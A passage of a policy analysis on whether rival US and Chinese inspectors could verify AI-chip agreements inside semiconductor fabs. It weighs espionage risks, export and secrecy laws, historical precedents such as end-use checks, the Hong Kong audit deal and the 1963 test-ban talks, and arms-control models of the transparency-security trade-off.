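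Lohn's testimony deals only with Chinese spying. Chinese officials make similar accusations against the United States, and American documents support some of them. In 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from files leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers to look for links to the Chinese military and for ways to spy through Huawei's equipment. China's Ministry of State Security repeated the accusation in 2023 and dated the break-in to 2009.

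A newer Chinese accusation is closer to industrial espionage. In December 2024 China's national cybersecurity response center said it had dealt with attacks on two organizations, one of which designed advanced materials. It said a suspected US intelligence agency had stolen large amounts of trade secrets in the attacks. It did not name the victims, so the claim is hard to check.

The US government says it does not steal secrets to help American companies. A 2014 directive from President Obama forbade intelligence agencies to collect foreign trade secrets for that purpose but allowed them to do so to protect national security. Washington treats China's progress in advanced chips as a national security matter, so American agencies could seek SMIC's yield without violating the directive, and Beijing would have little reason to care whether Intel saw the figure.

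### Routes out of the company

The cases overlap, because an engineer who changes jobs may also copy files, but they can be sorted roughly by how the information left.

| Route | Examples | What left, or allegedly left | What an inspector would need to do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who join a competitor | Samsung to CXMT; TSMC to SMIC; Micron to UMC | Large parts of a process, along with people who could use it | An engineer willing to move |
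| Files or notes copied by staff | Samsung's handwritten recipe; the TSMC manager's 21 documents; Nanya | Exact settings and sequences | The document, and time alone with it |
| Suppliers and partners | Tokyo Electron; the partner company in Kim's case | Etching data; another company's technical data | A job with a supplier, or a contact there |
| Hacking | The Taiwanese companies; NXP | Designs and source code | A connection to the network |
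| Brief visits | Chen Li-ming in TSMC's meeting room | Photographs of a screen | A phone and an employee's help |

None of these thefts depended on a visitor looking at machines under escort. Even Chen Li-ming, who was in one sense a visitor, photographed a document that an employee had opened for him. The most valuable material was in writing, so precautions during inspections should start with documents, screens and private contact with staff, which matter more than covering the machines.

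The pattern is weaker evidence that escorted visits are safe. Companies usually catch a thief because he left a trace, such as an odd download or an oddly timed login, and an inspector who memorizes a figure leaves none. Even insiders can go undetected for years. The alleged copying at Samsung dates from 2016, but prosecutors did not charge the researcher until December 2025. An inspector with immunity might never appear in court records, because the host would probably send him home rather than try him.

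Employees also have far more opportunities to steal secrets than inspectors would. Suppose a chipmaker has 50,000 employees who each work 2,000 hours a year, and ten inspectors make four visits a year of five eight-hour days. The employees spend 100 million hours a year inside the company and the inspectors 1,600. If an inspector were a thousand times as likely as an employee to steal something in any given hour, inspectors would still commit fewer than 2 percent of the thefts. Ten cases drawn at random would have about an 85 percent chance of including no inspector.

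The real record is even less informative, because no rival state's inspectors have ever had regular access to a leading-edge fab. The calculation is somewhat reassuring for a host, since on those assumptions inspections would add less than 2 percent to the number of thefts. But it counts all thefts equally. A government that already had most of a recipe from a former employee could send an inspector to look for the missing steps, which might be worth more to it than another thousand files.

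## US and Chinese law, and past visits to each other's firms

American officials have visited Chinese chip plants, and Chinese engineers work legally for American chipmakers. In each case a government had to permit something its laws would otherwise restrict. An inspection agreement would need similar permission from both governments.

### A Chinese inspector in an American fab

The Export Administration Regulations control American exports that have both civilian and military uses. They also cover the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which Berkeley Lab's *Above EAR99* describes as a "deemed export." The release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. A Chinese citizen who had become a permanent resident of Canada would therefore be treated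 as Canadian, and one with a US green card would not count as foreign.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology is released when a foreigner's inspection of an item, "visual or other," reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. The rule was broader until 2016. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) listed visual inspection of American equipment and facilities without requiring that it reveal anything. Under the current rule, walking past a closed machine is probably not a release.

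Technology here means information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item. A fab's owner would probably not need a license to let an inspector count sealed boxes at the gate or scanners along a fixed route. The owner would need one to let the inspector read light doses in a scanner's log or follow wafers from step to step, because the inspector would then be learning how to make the chips. This applies to TSMC's Arizona fab too, since the regulations cover technology in the United States even if it came from Taiwan.

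Commerce usually applies a presumption of denial to license applications for leading-edge production technology for China. It could make an exception for inspectors whom the president had agreed to admit. But if each inspector needed a license, Commerce could reject people who had already been accepted under the agreement's designation procedure.

The regulations contain a better model. eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* exempts from licensing the technology that OPCW inspectors learn by looking at American equipment or talking to staff. The exemption also covers their later use abroad of personal knowledge they acquired in the United States, presumably because that knowledge can't be taken back. It applies only if confidential business information stays protected. China belongs to the convention, so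 a Chinese citizen on an OPCW team could lawfully see controlled technology in an American chemical plant.

The exemption for nuclear safeguards is narrower. It covers goods and software sent to the IAEA and Euratom, and does not mention technology that inspectors see. In eCFR's June 2026 text, no exemption mentions inspections of chips or AI. One clause covers cooperative programs with foreign governments, but the exporter needs a contract with a US agency and a written authorization listing what the exporter may release. TSMC might be able to meet those conditions, but other rules limit the use of such exemptions for advanced-chip technology.

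The Commerce Department could write a new exemption for fab inspections without an act of Congress. A later administration could remove it just as easily, so Beijing would probably want the right of access written into a treaty.

### An American inspector in a Chinese fab

An American inspecting a Chinese fab might face her greatest legal risk from her own notes. Under the version of China's Counter-Espionage Law that took effect in July 2023, espionage includes stealing or illegally providing state secrets and other documents and data related to national security and interests, a phrase the law does not define. Data on a fab's monthly output might qualify, particularly if some of its chips go to the military.

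China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, extends to secrets about the economy, science and technology, and forbids taking documents that contain them out of the country without approval. Under the Criminal Law, obtaining state secrets or intelligence for a foreign organization usually carries five to ten years in prison, and the most serious cases can bring a life sentence or death.

The State Secrets Law also lets officials approve the release of a secret for cooperation with foreigners, who must sign a confidentiality agreement. Beijing could use this procedure to clear a list of figures before each inspection. An inspector who recorded anything not on the list would still risk arrest. The risk would be greatest for a sketch of an undeclared machine, which would also be the best evidence she could bring home.

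Immunity would protect an inspector in China from prosecution, but she would also need a guarantee that she could leave. Chinese authorities can impose an exit ban on someone who has not been convicted of a crime. In July 2025 the State Department confirmed that China had prevented a US Patent and Trademark Office employee on a private trip from going home.

Chinese staff who answered an American inspector's questions would have no immunity. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign law enforcement agency without official approval. It would probably cover requests from the US Commerce Department's export officers, who enforce US law. In March 2023 Chinese police detained five local employees of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and released them two years later. An engineer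 at SMIC who remembered that case would leave his manager to answer. Private interviews would be of little use unless Beijing promised in writing not to punish employees for honest answers.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 would also worry the American host, because it requires citizens and organizations to support and assist the state's intelligence work. A Chinese inspector who returned from Arizona could not lawfully refuse to tell an intelligence officer what he had seen. A clause like ABACC's Article XIV, which leaves each country to punish its own inspectors for leaks, would conflict with that duty unless China also changed its law. The United States imposes no such general duty, although an American inspector employed by the government would find it hard to refuse a request from the CIA.

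China has also moved to protect its own chipmaking methods. *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) describes a draft rule that would require a license to export a method of bonding wafers for flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. The rule could obstruct reported deals in which Samsung and SK hynix would license patents from YMTC, China's leading flash maker. Under such a rule, American inspectors at a plant like YMTC's would face Chinese export controls as well as the secrecy laws.

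### End-use checks

US Commerce Department officials have been visiting Chinese companies since 1998 to carry out end-use checks. They check that a buyer of controlled American goods is genuine, or that the goods are in the declared place and used for the declared purpose. The checks began after President Clinton's summit in Beijing that June, and a little over two years later the department announced that it had completed its hundredth.

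The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the early checks by officials in China did not include any semiconductor manufacturing equipment, according to USINFO (2002), a US government news service. Another 700 checks on other goods were still outstanding.

In April 2004 the two commerce ministries agreed on procedures for the visits (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion*, 2004). That October Kenneth Juster, a senior Commerce official, said that teams were making their scheduled visits without "any resistance" and had found no diversions (USINFO, 2004). The Chinese side had helped draw up the timetable, so a company that was diverting equipment would have had time to prepare.

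The agreement made more visits possible, but few were to chip plants. Its text is classified, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008). GAO found that Commerce approved 1,466 licenses for chipmaking equipment and materials for China in fiscal years 2002 to 2007, and that 903 of them required a check after shipment, an average of about 150 a year for chipmaking goods alone. Commerce would not let GAO publish how many checks it had carried out, but GAO described them as limited.

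Delays continued, and by 2022 the two governments were in dispute over them. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China* mentions reports that Beijing persistently refused to schedule checks on time. In October 2022 Commerce began to penalize companies when their government delayed checks. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022), Commerce would put a company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder to buy American goods, if the host government had not allowed a check within 60 days of the request. After 60 more days Commerce could move the company to the Entity List, which cuts off most controlled exports unless Commerce grants a license.

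The penalty falls on a company for its government's actions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) acknowledges that the cause may be outside the company's control. The rule added 31 Chinese organizations to the list, including YMTC, and removed nine after successful checks.

The threat seems to have worked quickly. In December 2022 Alan Estevez, who then ran Commerce's export controls, saw a "change in attitude" at China's commerce ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List* reports that Commerce removed 27 more names from the Unverified List soon afterward. But Commerce moved YMTC to the Entity List that December because of the risk that it would supply Huawei and another blacklisted company, so letting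 inspectors in might not have kept it off that list.

Even the stricter deadlines are far too long for an AI agreement. A wafer takes three months to make, so a batch started on the day Commerce asked for a visit could leave the fab before the 120-day deadline. By comparison, the host at Aramar, the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant, had two hours to admit inspectors.

An end-use check is also much easier than an inventory of a whole fab, because the officials know which American machine they came to see. Money limits the number of visits too. Avellar (2026) argues in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that on-site inspections are effective, but so costly and labor-intensive that Commerce should keep them for high-risk exports. As of July 2026, the bureau responsible still had a small budget and outdated technology. Remote video would be cheaper, but the host could fake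 it with AI.

### Easier exports in return for reviews

The Commerce Department came closest to a right to inspect Chinese fabs through the validated end-user program, which it started in June 2007. Chinese companies that passed a security review could buy specified American goods without individual licenses. In return, they had to keep records and accept on-site reviews, which GAO describes as more comprehensive than end-use checks.

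Commerce named the first five companies that October, including two that ran fabs, SMIC and Shanghai Hua Hong NEC. The five had bought about $54.3 million of licensed American goods in 2006, or 18 percent of all such exports to China, according to FreightWaves' *Commerce approves first 5 Chinese firms for VEU status*. According to GAO, SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, could produce 65-nanometer chips in mid-2008, when American companies were making 45-nanometer ones. SMIC had therefore promised to admit American officials to fabs about one generation behind the leading edge.

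Beijing had made no such promise. GAO reported that in the month Commerce named the companies, China's commerce ministry barred Chinese organizations from hosting foreign governments for interviews or investigations about export controls without its permission. The ministry also asked Commerce not to approve more companies until the two sides had agreed on terms. A company's consent to inspection therefore had little effect until its government also consented, and the same would be true of a promise by TSMC or SMIC today.

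The Commerce Department threatened to suspend the VEU program, and the two governments signed an agreement in Beijing at midnight on January 12, 2009, eight days before President Bush left office. WTTL's *VEU Deal with Chinese Could Clear Five More Applications* (2009) reported that the agreement let American officials audit the companies' compliance records and interview their employees, while the older arrangement allowed only physical inspection of the goods. According to GAO, reviews then began.

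This agreement is also classified. The public record does not show how many fabs the officials entered, whether they went into the cleanrooms or what they wrote down. The record is good evidence that Beijing would let Americans question employees at a chip plant when exports depended on it, but it gives little indication of whether anyone's secrets leaked.

The program later benefited mainly foreign-owned plants. Commerce added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020. In 2023 it let a small group of foreign chipmakers bring most American equipment into their Chinese fabs without licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security called this a "loophole" when it ended the arrangement in August 2025, and removed Samsung and SK Hynix plants and a former Intel plant in Dalian from the program. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, said Washington was acting out of selfishness and had turned export controls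 into a tool.

Annual licenses have replaced the program. Samsung and SK Hynix received theirs for 2026 (The Standard, *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*), and TSMC obtained one for its Nanjing fab (Cao, 2025, *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*). The two Korean companies have been spending more on equipment for their Chinese flash plants, with upgrades planned through 2027, even though their access to Western machines has become less predictable (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*). Washington could demand visits each time a license comes up for renewal. But these plants belong to companies from friendly countries, and China would not make its best AI chips there.

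### Engineers already inside

Foreigners with far more expertise than a typical export officer work in fabs every day, because chipmakers need equipment suppliers to install and repair their machines. *Samsung's Texas fab gains momentum with the arrival of ASML engineers* (Wang, 2026) reports that engineers from ASML's Korean unit arrived at Samsung's Texas plant in June 2026 for roughly six to eight weeks. At 40 hours a week, each engineer would spend 240 to 320 hours there, as much time as six to eight five-day inspections.

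Americans did similar work in China's most advanced fabs until 2022, when Washington stopped most of it. Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) dates the new limits on Americans' activities to October 12 of that year. Under those limits, Americans needed a license to support production at Chinese plants making logic chips of roughly the 14-nanometer class or better, or the more advanced kinds of memory. American toolmakers withdrew staff from YMTC within days, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

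China accepted these engineers even though any of them could have been reporting to an American intelligence agency. Its fabs needed them, and a company could ask the supplier to replace someone it distrusted. An inspector, by contrast, does not help the fab produce chips, and the host cannot choose her replacement. The history suggests that Chinese security officials can tolerate Americans in a cleanroom if the benefit is large enough. It also means that some Americans already know a good deal about Chinese fabs, though their knowledge is several years old.

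Chinese citizens work for American chip companies too. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains that a company sponsoring a foreigner for certain work visas must state whether the job will require a deemed-export license. The Commerce Department has granted many such licenses for Chinese engineers, although companies complained in 2019 that approvals had slowed. In September 2024 the department tightened control of the technology for gate-all-around transistors, which the 2-nanometer generation uses, but let companies keep sharing it with Chinese staff they already employed.

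American law therefore doesn't treat Chinese citizenship alone as a reason to keep someone away from advanced chipmaking. But an employer chooses its engineers, can monitor their computers and can fire them, and they may hope to settle in the United States. A Chinese inspector's career, by contrast, would depend on Beijing. He would add less risk than his nationality suggests if the fab already employed many Chinese engineers, and more if he could see something the company kept from them.

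### Audit files in Hong Kong

The two governments have dealt with state secrets most openly in a dispute over audit inspections. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade, China kept it from inspecting auditors in China, arguing partly that their files might contain state secrets. In December 2020, Congress passed a law to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three consecutive years. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

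Beijing signed an agreement on August 26, 2022. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting the mainland firm KPMG Huazhen and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December, the board announced that it had obtained complete access. In reports published the following May, it identified serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits it had examined. The inspectors probably would not have found so many problems if they had seen only harmless files.

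The two sides described the arrangement differently. The PCAOB stressed that it alone chose the firms and audits, saw complete files with nothing blacked out, kept whatever information it needed and could interview anyone involved. China's securities regulator said that the Americans would obtain documents through the Chinese side, which would also take part in interviews. Both accounts can be true, since Chinese officials apparently took part but could not withhold any of the files.

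The inspectors could read files containing certain information, such as personal data, but could not copy them. Some of the most sensitive material never reached the inspectors. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which would eventually put their audits beyond the PCAOB's reach. In February 2023, China also revised its secrecy rules for companies listed abroad, which require a company to get approval before giving state secrets to its auditor. The audit files should therefore contain few state secrets.

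Parts of this would suit fabs. Inspectors could read production records in Hong Kong, away from the fab's engineers and machines, and visit the fab only to check a sample of the entries. But auditors write their files for outsiders to review, whereas a process recipe is meant for the people who run the line. China could also accept taking five companies off an exchange, but if it withdrew its five most sensitive fabs from an AI agreement, there would be little left to inspect.

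By the end of 2023, the PCAOB had inspected firms that held 99 percent of the market for auditing US-listed companies from mainland China and Hong Kong, which makes the agreement the most successful of these arrangements. The threat behind it was unusually large, since more than a hundred Chinese companies could have lost their American listings. The United States can still impose the trading ban if Beijing blocks access again.

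Washington has no comparable threat to make SMIC open its most advanced fab. SMIC and YMTC are already on the Entity List, so Washington can't threaten to add them for refusing a visit. It could offer to relax export controls instead, but that would help China make the chips the agreement was supposed to limit.

It could also offer access to American fabs, which no earlier arrangement has done. The end-use checks and validated end-user reviews sent American officials to China but gave Chinese officials no matching right. The terms of the audit agreement were reciprocal, according to China's regulator, but it covered accounting firms, and few American ones audit companies listed in China. Neither government has had to decide what the other's officials may see inside its own leading-edge fabs.

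## Models of the trade-off and proposals for AI agreements

A government that admits a rival's inspectors has to show them enough to prove that it is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it would be better off without the agreement. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem largely explains why countries so seldom agree to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), they model the problem mathematically and compare the model with three periods of history.

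### Two requirements for a deal

In the model, one state, the host, could arm in secret, and another state wants to prevent this. They can avoid an arms race or a war through a deal in which the other state rewards the host for restraint, for instance with a better settlement of their disputes. The host can admit inspectors or keep them out.

Suppose each attempt to arm costs the host k and succeeds with probability λ. Everyone can see a success. If the attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present. A host that gets caught loses its reward, which can be at most S, the amount the two states save by not racing or fighting. Successful arming would be worth G more to the host than punishment. Leaving out a small discount for the future, a deal can stop the host from cheating if

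(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

With invented values of S = 10, λ = 0.1, G = 60 and k = 1, the right side is 5, and the inspecting state needs at least a 44 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If G rises to 80, the minimum rises to 67 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

Their security requirement sets a maximum on how much inspectors can see. The more inspectors see, the more their government would gain by breaking the deal and attacking or starting an arms race. Beyond some point, it would rather do that than keep paying the host. If that point came at 60 percent in the example, the two states could make a deal when G was 60 but not when it was 80.

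If inspectors learned only whether the host was complying, the two states could always find a deal, no matter how strong the temptation to cheat, and even if detection were uncertain. The obstacle is that inspectors also learn other things about the host. This problem is worse when the limited item is small or resembles civilian goods, because inspectors then have to look more closely, and when the host keeps other secrets in the same place. AI chips are small and are made on the same production lines as phone processors, in buildings full of trade secrets.

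Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out some things that matter in a fab. Its inspectors never raise false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say a modest number would not change their results, but frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain. A fab whose yield fluctuates could cause many. Both states in the model also know each other's costs and strengths, which Washington and Beijing do not. More importantly, exposure matters in the model only because it would help the other state in a war or an arms race. A chipmaker could use a stolen recipe in ordinary trade while both governments kept the agreement, so the model probably understates the problem for commercial secrets.

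The historical evidence includes Iraq in the 1990s, where some of the units hiding weapons material also guarded Saddam Hussein. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would reveal its low stocks, or what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard." Britain and other powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build in plain view, so the limits needed no inspectors.

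Coe and Vaynman describe a cleaner comparison from the Cold War in their online appendix. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with inspections on both sides, but its officials privately concluded that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American production plants. The talks failed. Satellites later made it possible to count launchers from space, and the SALT I agreement limited launchers without inspectors.

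These cases fit the model, but Coe and Vaynman chose them and judged the severity of the trade-off mostly from what officials said at the time. Officials may cite espionage when they dislike an agreement for other reasons. Coe and Vaynman's least convincing claim is that the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had not exposed Saddam. They assume that Washington would have settled for disarmament even though it was trying to overthrow him. In a later book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics and argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals uncertain enough to try an agreement.

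### Three inspections or seven

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. American scientists said that instruments outside the Soviet Union could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect some of the suspicious sites. For several years it asked for about 20 visits a year, to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, according to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. By April 1963 the United States and Britain had reduced their request to seven, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three, according to a joint letter to him from John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

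There were about 100 tremors a year if 20 visits would have covered a fifth of them. The table assumes that five of the 100 were secret tests and that inspectors chose sites at random.

| Visits a year | Chance of reaching at least one of the five tests | Land inspected, at 500 square miles a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 1,500 square miles |
| 7 | 31% | 3,500 square miles |
| 20 | 68% | 10,000 square miles |

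Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin mentioned the 500 square miles to Secretary of State Dean Rusk. Seven visits of that size would have covered about 0.04 percent of the Soviet Union. Inspectors would have done better than the table suggests, because they would have gone to the most suspicious tremors, but they could also have chosen the tremors nearest a suspected missile base. Khrushchev often said that more than three visits would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

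US officials tried to reassure Khrushchev. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, offered to accept any reasonable precaution against espionage by inspectors travelling to a site. *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Soviet Ambassador* records Rusk telling Dobrynin that they could work out techniques "which could not possibly involve espionage." Rusk also said he would have to oppose a treaty with only two or three inspections.

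On July 15, in Moscow, Khrushchev withdrew even those. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, the American negotiator, Harriman, reported that Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman replied that Khrushchev could keep someone in the room. Khrushchev said the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. The same objection applies to relying on escorts to prevent spying in a fab.

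Escorts might not have kept inspectors from seeing what Khrushchev most wanted to hide, the Soviet Union's relative weakness. Llewellyn Thompson, the departing US ambassador, thought in 1962 that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that Washington wanted to locate his missiles but probably cared more about concealing this weakness, according to a telegram quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Burr and Montford report that Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position." Beijing could have a similar worry about fabs, because an honest count of SMIC's output would show Washington how well its export controls were working.

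In August the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside, but not underground. The model predicts this outcome, but espionage was not the only obstacle to a full ban. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go on testing, and any treaty had to get through the Senate. The two sides were also closer on the number of visits than they appeared to be. Burr and Montford found that Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the sides could agree on how to carry them out. They never did, because Moscow wanted to settle the number first and Washington the procedures.

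### A simple acceptance test

A cruder calculation than Coe and Vaynman's can include commercial losses. A government should accept inspections if

security gain > added probability of a leak × loss from the leak.

The numbers below are invented. The amounts are in billions of dollars over the life of an agreement.

| | Nuclear inspections like ABACC's | US–China fab visits, for the United States |
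|---|---|---|
| Security gain | 5 | 5 |
| Added probability of a leak | 4% | 10% |
| Loss from the leak | 1 | 150 |
| Expected loss | 0.04 | 15 |
| Accept? | Yes | No |

The $1 billion is roughly what Brazilian officials said they had spent on their centrifuges, and the $150 billion represents several years' lead in chipmaking. Both columns use the same gain so that it does not affect the comparison.

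The result depends mainly on the size of the loss. The fab's expected loss would be $6 billion with ABACC's lower probability, still more than the gain, but only $0.1 billion with ABACC's smaller loss. Better vetting of inspectors would therefore not be enough, and the host would also have to limit the loss from the worst leak. At a probability of 10 percent, the United States could accept inspections if it kept that loss below $50 billion. This may be achievable, since a short escorted visit is unlikely to reveal a whole recipe.

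The expected loss from inspections depends on how much they raise the probability that China gets the secret. Suppose China already has a 30 percent chance of getting the same secret from hackers or former employees. An inspector with an independent 10 percent chance raises the total to 37 percent, so the visits add seven percentage points rather than 10, and the expected loss falls to $10.5 billion.

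Governments would disagree most about how much the agreement is worth. A president who valued it at $20 billion would accept the visits under the original estimates, and one who thought it would prevent human extinction would accept them even if a leak were certain. The calculation also doesn't account for who bears the loss, which could fall on TSMC while the United States gained the security.

### Does reciprocity deter spying?

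When inspections are mutual, a country caught spying risks losing its own access to the other's fabs. Suppose it could steal secrets worth $10 billion, with a 30 percent chance of getting caught and losing an agreement worth $50 billion. Its expected penalty of $15 billion is more than the secrets are worth, so it would be better off not stealing them.

Now suppose China could steal secrets worth $40 billion from American fabs, while the United States could steal only $5 billion from Chinese ones. The same threat would still deter Washington but not Beijing, which would refrain from spying only if its chance of getting caught reached 80 percent. Washington could retaliate by spying on SMIC, but that would cost China at most $5 billion.

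Ending the agreement would be a stronger punishment, but Washington would lose the agreement too and might decide to tolerate some theft. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations of arms control agreements because it wants to protect the process. If Beijing expected the same reluctance over spying, reciprocity would deter it even less.

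Punishing a violation also depends on knowing who committed it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues contrast wars between states, where everyone knows who attacked, with cyberattacks, where the victim often does not. They think this helps explain why such wars are rare and cyberattacks are common. Theft by an inspector who memorizes a figure is more like a cyberattack, because it is hard to trace.

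The two countries would be looking for different things, however. In 1951 the CIA expected that if the superpowers inspected each other, the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" in atomic research, but the United States would gain more general information because Soviet society was so closed. Inspections of fabs could have a similar result, with China learning more about how to make chips and the United States learning more about China's production capacity. Each government would then have valuable access to lose, but also more reason to abuse it.

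Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two states that inspect each other and find that a severe enough trade-off for either state rules out a deal, so one side's low risk cannot be relied on to offset the other's high risk.

### What the AI proposals say about secrecy

In 2023, Baker argued from the nuclear record that governments could manage concerns about secrecy if engineers first developed private and secure ways to check AI chips. His evidence was that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the two superpowers even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. But Baker was discussing chips in data centers, where the main secrets are the owner's software and data, and an instrument that protects those would not protect the process used to make the chip.

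Scher and Thiergart assume that governments have substantial political will to cooperate. They suggest that physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready. In a fab, that would mean exposing more now because better instruments are not yet available. Where possible, they prefer less intrusive methods, such as chips that report only their general location. But a counterintelligence service would dispute much of what the assumption of political will takes for granted.

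In the Oxford report, which deals with the problem most directly, Harack and colleagues treat Coe and Vaynman's trade-off as the central political challenge for some agreements. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, but still think workable compromises are likely for most of the agreements they examine. They note that they do not fully explore corporate secrets, but that methods good enough for armies could probably protect companies too. This is plausible in a data center, where software might check a computation without revealing the data, but doubtful in a fab, where the yield figures that inspectors need as evidence are also the company's secret. The gap matters because they also recommend concentrating on the early stages of AI production, including the supply chain for chips.

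In their 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence, Scher and colleagues accept leaks as worthwhile, so in the acceptance test their case depends on an enormous security gain. Baker's argument has the most historical support, but the evidence comes from places where inspectors could do their work without learning how to make the product.

### Four remedies

Precautions against spying can also reduce what inspectors can confirm. In the invented fab example, a precaution that did not reduce confidence would have to remove two-thirds of the $15 billion expected loss before the United States could accept visits. It would have to remove 73 percent of the loss if it reduced the security gain by a fifth, and 83 percent if it reduced the gain by half.

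| Remedy | Espionage it prevents | Confidence it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse inspectors | Visits by people the host already suspects | Little, unless the host rejects the best specialists |
| Inspectors from third countries | Most direct spying by the rival, unless it recruits one of them | Some, because both governments must trust their neutrality and skill |
| Jointly examined instruments in place of people | Memorizing, and recruitment of staff | Anything the instruments cannot measure |
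| Gate monitoring only | Nearly all observation of the process | Knowledge of what is on the wafers and what is still inside |

Refusal rights are unlikely to remove two-thirds of the risk, since they stop only known spies.

Coe and Vaynman note that a third party that reported only whether the host was complying would in principle avoid the trade-off altogether. In practice, each government would have to believe that the third party would report a violation and that the rival had not infiltrated the third party, as the United States reportedly infiltrated UNSCOM. Third countries with the necessary expertise, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, also have chip companies with their own interest in the host's secrets.

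Khrushchev's behavior in 1963 suggests that a host may accept instruments even when it refuses inspectors. At the meeting where he ruled out all inspectors, he agreed to "black boxes," automatic stations that would record tremors on Soviet soil. Kennedy had asked for stations in the areas with the most earthquakes, and for American or international observers to check them periodically with portable seismometers. The instruments would therefore have reduced the need for visits but not eliminated it. A sealed counter on a lithography scanner would need similar checks, and both governments would have to trust how it processed the data. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure for data centers "a tall order."

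Gate monitoring does most to prevent espionage, and the INF Treaty shows that rivals can accept monitoring that misses some violations. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations from the inspections they planned, but thought the inspections would reveal enough. How much monitoring is enough depends on the limit being enforced. Coe and Vaynman point out that holding a technically skilled state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because cheating would change the balance of power less. Similarly, gate monitoring might be enough for an agreement that could tolerate 100,000 hidden AI chips, but would not be if 5,000 were dangerous. A 1 percent error in counting the wafers inside a large fab would conceal about 100,000 chips.

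Visits inside the fab should then be judged by what they add to gate monitoring. If gate monitoring alone secured $4 billion of the $5 billion gain, visits could add at most $1 billion, so they would be worthwhile only if their expected loss were less than that.

### Skeptics and proponents

The National Institute for Public Policy doubts that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. If they treat AI this way, the security gain from an agreement is much smaller than its supporters think. If there were only a one-in-five chance that China would comply, the expected gain would shrink from $5 billion to $1 billion, while the expected loss from leaks would stay the same. The gain also builds up only while both sides keep the agreement, but a secret that leaks in the first year is still lost if the agreement collapses in the third. A government that planned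 to cheat might even sign mainly to get its inspectors into the other side's fabs.

Proponents can answer that governments have overestimated the dangers of inspections before. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty, then decided that it could not accept them at its own plants. The Soviet leadership came to think that its generals opposed inspections more to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence than to protect military power. The two sides reached an agreement by 1987, chiefly because they had narrowed the inspections and reassessed what inspectors would learn. An analysis in War on the Rocks found that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

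Proponents could also answer the point about timing by suggesting that fabs open in stages. The Soviet Union proposed something similar in 1959, linking the amount of inspection to the amount of disarmament. Baker found that all of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The superpowers, for example, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. The United States and China could begin with gate monitoring and allow visits inside only after several years of compliance, so that an early collapse of the agreement would do little harm to either side. But the fabs with the most valuable secrets, which make the most powerful AI chips, would then open last.
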